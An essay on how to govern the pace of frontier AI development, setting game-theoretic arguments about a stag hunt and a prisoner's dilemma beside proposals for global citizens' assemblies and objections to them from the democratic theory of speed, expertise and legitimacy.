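Eleven days after Amodei's first essay, Landemore and Tang (2026) argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that company leaders cannot simply agree to slow down. American companies say that China will win if they do, and each government fears that the other will use any restraint to get ahead.

Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter settles for the hare only if he expects someone else to leave.

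The difference comes down to one number. Suppose that slowing down together is worth 4 to each of two rivals, and that slowing down alone is worth 0:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, a company that thinks its rival will slow down with probability q expects a payoff of 4q if it slows down and 3 if it races. It should slow down if q is above 75%. If there are five rivals who decide independently and must all keep their word, the company has to be about 94% sure of each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust doesn't help.

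Landemore and Tang choose the stag hunt because they think a temporary lead in unsafe AI could ruin everyone, including the leader. People who share that fear may well slow down if they can trust their rivals. Someone who believes the leader in AI will come out ahead will put the payoff from racing against a slower rival at 5, and will race anyway. Governments therefore have to be convinced that the danger is real before building trust can solve the problem.

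Landemore and Tang think trust requires verification and a witness whom all the rivals believe. Evaluators inside the companies could verify safety claims, but each company hires its evaluators and sets the risk thresholds they apply, so their approval can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Amodei partly saw this problem. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him admitting of Anthropic's own safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators with full access could report what Anthropic left out, but Chinese officials would still have doubts about who chose them.

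Landemore and Tang therefore want a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. In her August essay, Landemore had proposed three stages for a broader deliberation on what AI is for:

1. AI models consult people around the world and produce a draft within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
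3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, lead up to a global assembly, which the United Nations would be the natural body to convene.

The result would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades.

A global assembly could set a limit that no company or government had written, which would remove one reason for distrust. It would help less with verification, because its members couldn't tell whether a data centre was secretly training a larger model. They would have to rely on evaluators, whom somebody would have to choose and pay. In a 100-seat assembly with seats allocated by population, about 17 members would come from China and four from the United States. The US government would be unlikely to accept the assembly's verdict on how fast American companies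 may develop AI, and the Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their own government.

The first stage has a different weakness, because Landemore would run it on the AI companies' platforms, the only ones that reach enough people fast enough. She acknowledges that models are not neutral. The Economist compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that they often held more extreme values than the average respondent. The later stages are meant to correct this, but an early draft can shape all of them.

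### Complexity and speed

Citizens' assemblies have dealt with problems about as complex as those raised by AI by learning from experts and questioning them. The usual objection to public panels is that laypeople can't judge technical matters. Ovadya and colleagues agree that laypeople shouldn't make technical decisions, just as nobody wants an amateur to diagnose an illness, but many decisions about AI depend heavily on values.

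For example, an assembly could decide how many times worse a harmful release is than a needless delay. If it answered 24, testers would recommend withholding any model with more than a 4% chance of causing serious harm. The members wouldn't need to know how the tests worked, but they would need a good idea of what happens to patients when a hospital loses its records.

This division of labour works less well when experts disagree about the facts. If one witness puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and another at 0.01%, the members' answer of 24 won't settle whether to release the model. The members are no better placed than a minister to tell which witness is right. They also all hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes won't have the independence that jury theorems require. More time helps. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent about 100 hours on gene splicing, far more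 than the Swiss members could have spent in their four days.

Assemblies are also slow. The French convention met seven times over several months, and Ter-Minassian sets out the argument that AI develops too fast for this and that urgent decisions need experts. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* replies that slowing things down a little may be part of the purpose. Such a delay is reasonable when making a law, but not when responding to an attack on a hospital.

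*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* gives a better answer. An assembly can meet in advance to limit what officials may do in an emergency, and later assemblies can review whether the officials acted legitimately. For instance, members could decide that officials may suspend a model for up to ten days without publishing their evidence. An assembly would have to revisit such rules regularly, because the next model might be dangerous in ways that members had never considered.

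### Members whom nobody elected

Altman's objection to "unelected private companies" also applies to assemblies, since nobody votes for their members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont develops this point in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Supporters say that an assembly's members resemble the public and that deliberation improves their opinions. Lafont points out that members whose opinions have changed no longer think like the public. If their decisions are binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to a small group of people they didn't choose and can't remove. This is uncomfortably close to rule by experts, since a better-informed minority decides for everyone else, even if its members learned about the subject in only two weekends.

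Landemore argues that a lottery is more equal than an election, because everyone has the same chance of a seat and nobody needs money or charm to win one. The Swiss figures show that practice falls far short of this, since only people who can spare four days have any chance of a seat. An equal chance of power also doesn't give people control over those who hold it. If an assembly approved the hacking model and a hospital was then attacked, a patient there couldn't vote against the assembly, as they could against a minister who had approved the model.

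Lafont would keep assemblies but use them to provoke and inform public debate, leaving the decision to citizens and their representatives. Ireland did something like this with abortion. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising it, and 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in a referendum the next year. A referendum on a single AI model would be pointless, because the model would probably be obsolete before the vote. But a limit on acceptable risk could apply to many models, so a legislature would have time to debate an assembly's proposal and hold a recorded vote on it.
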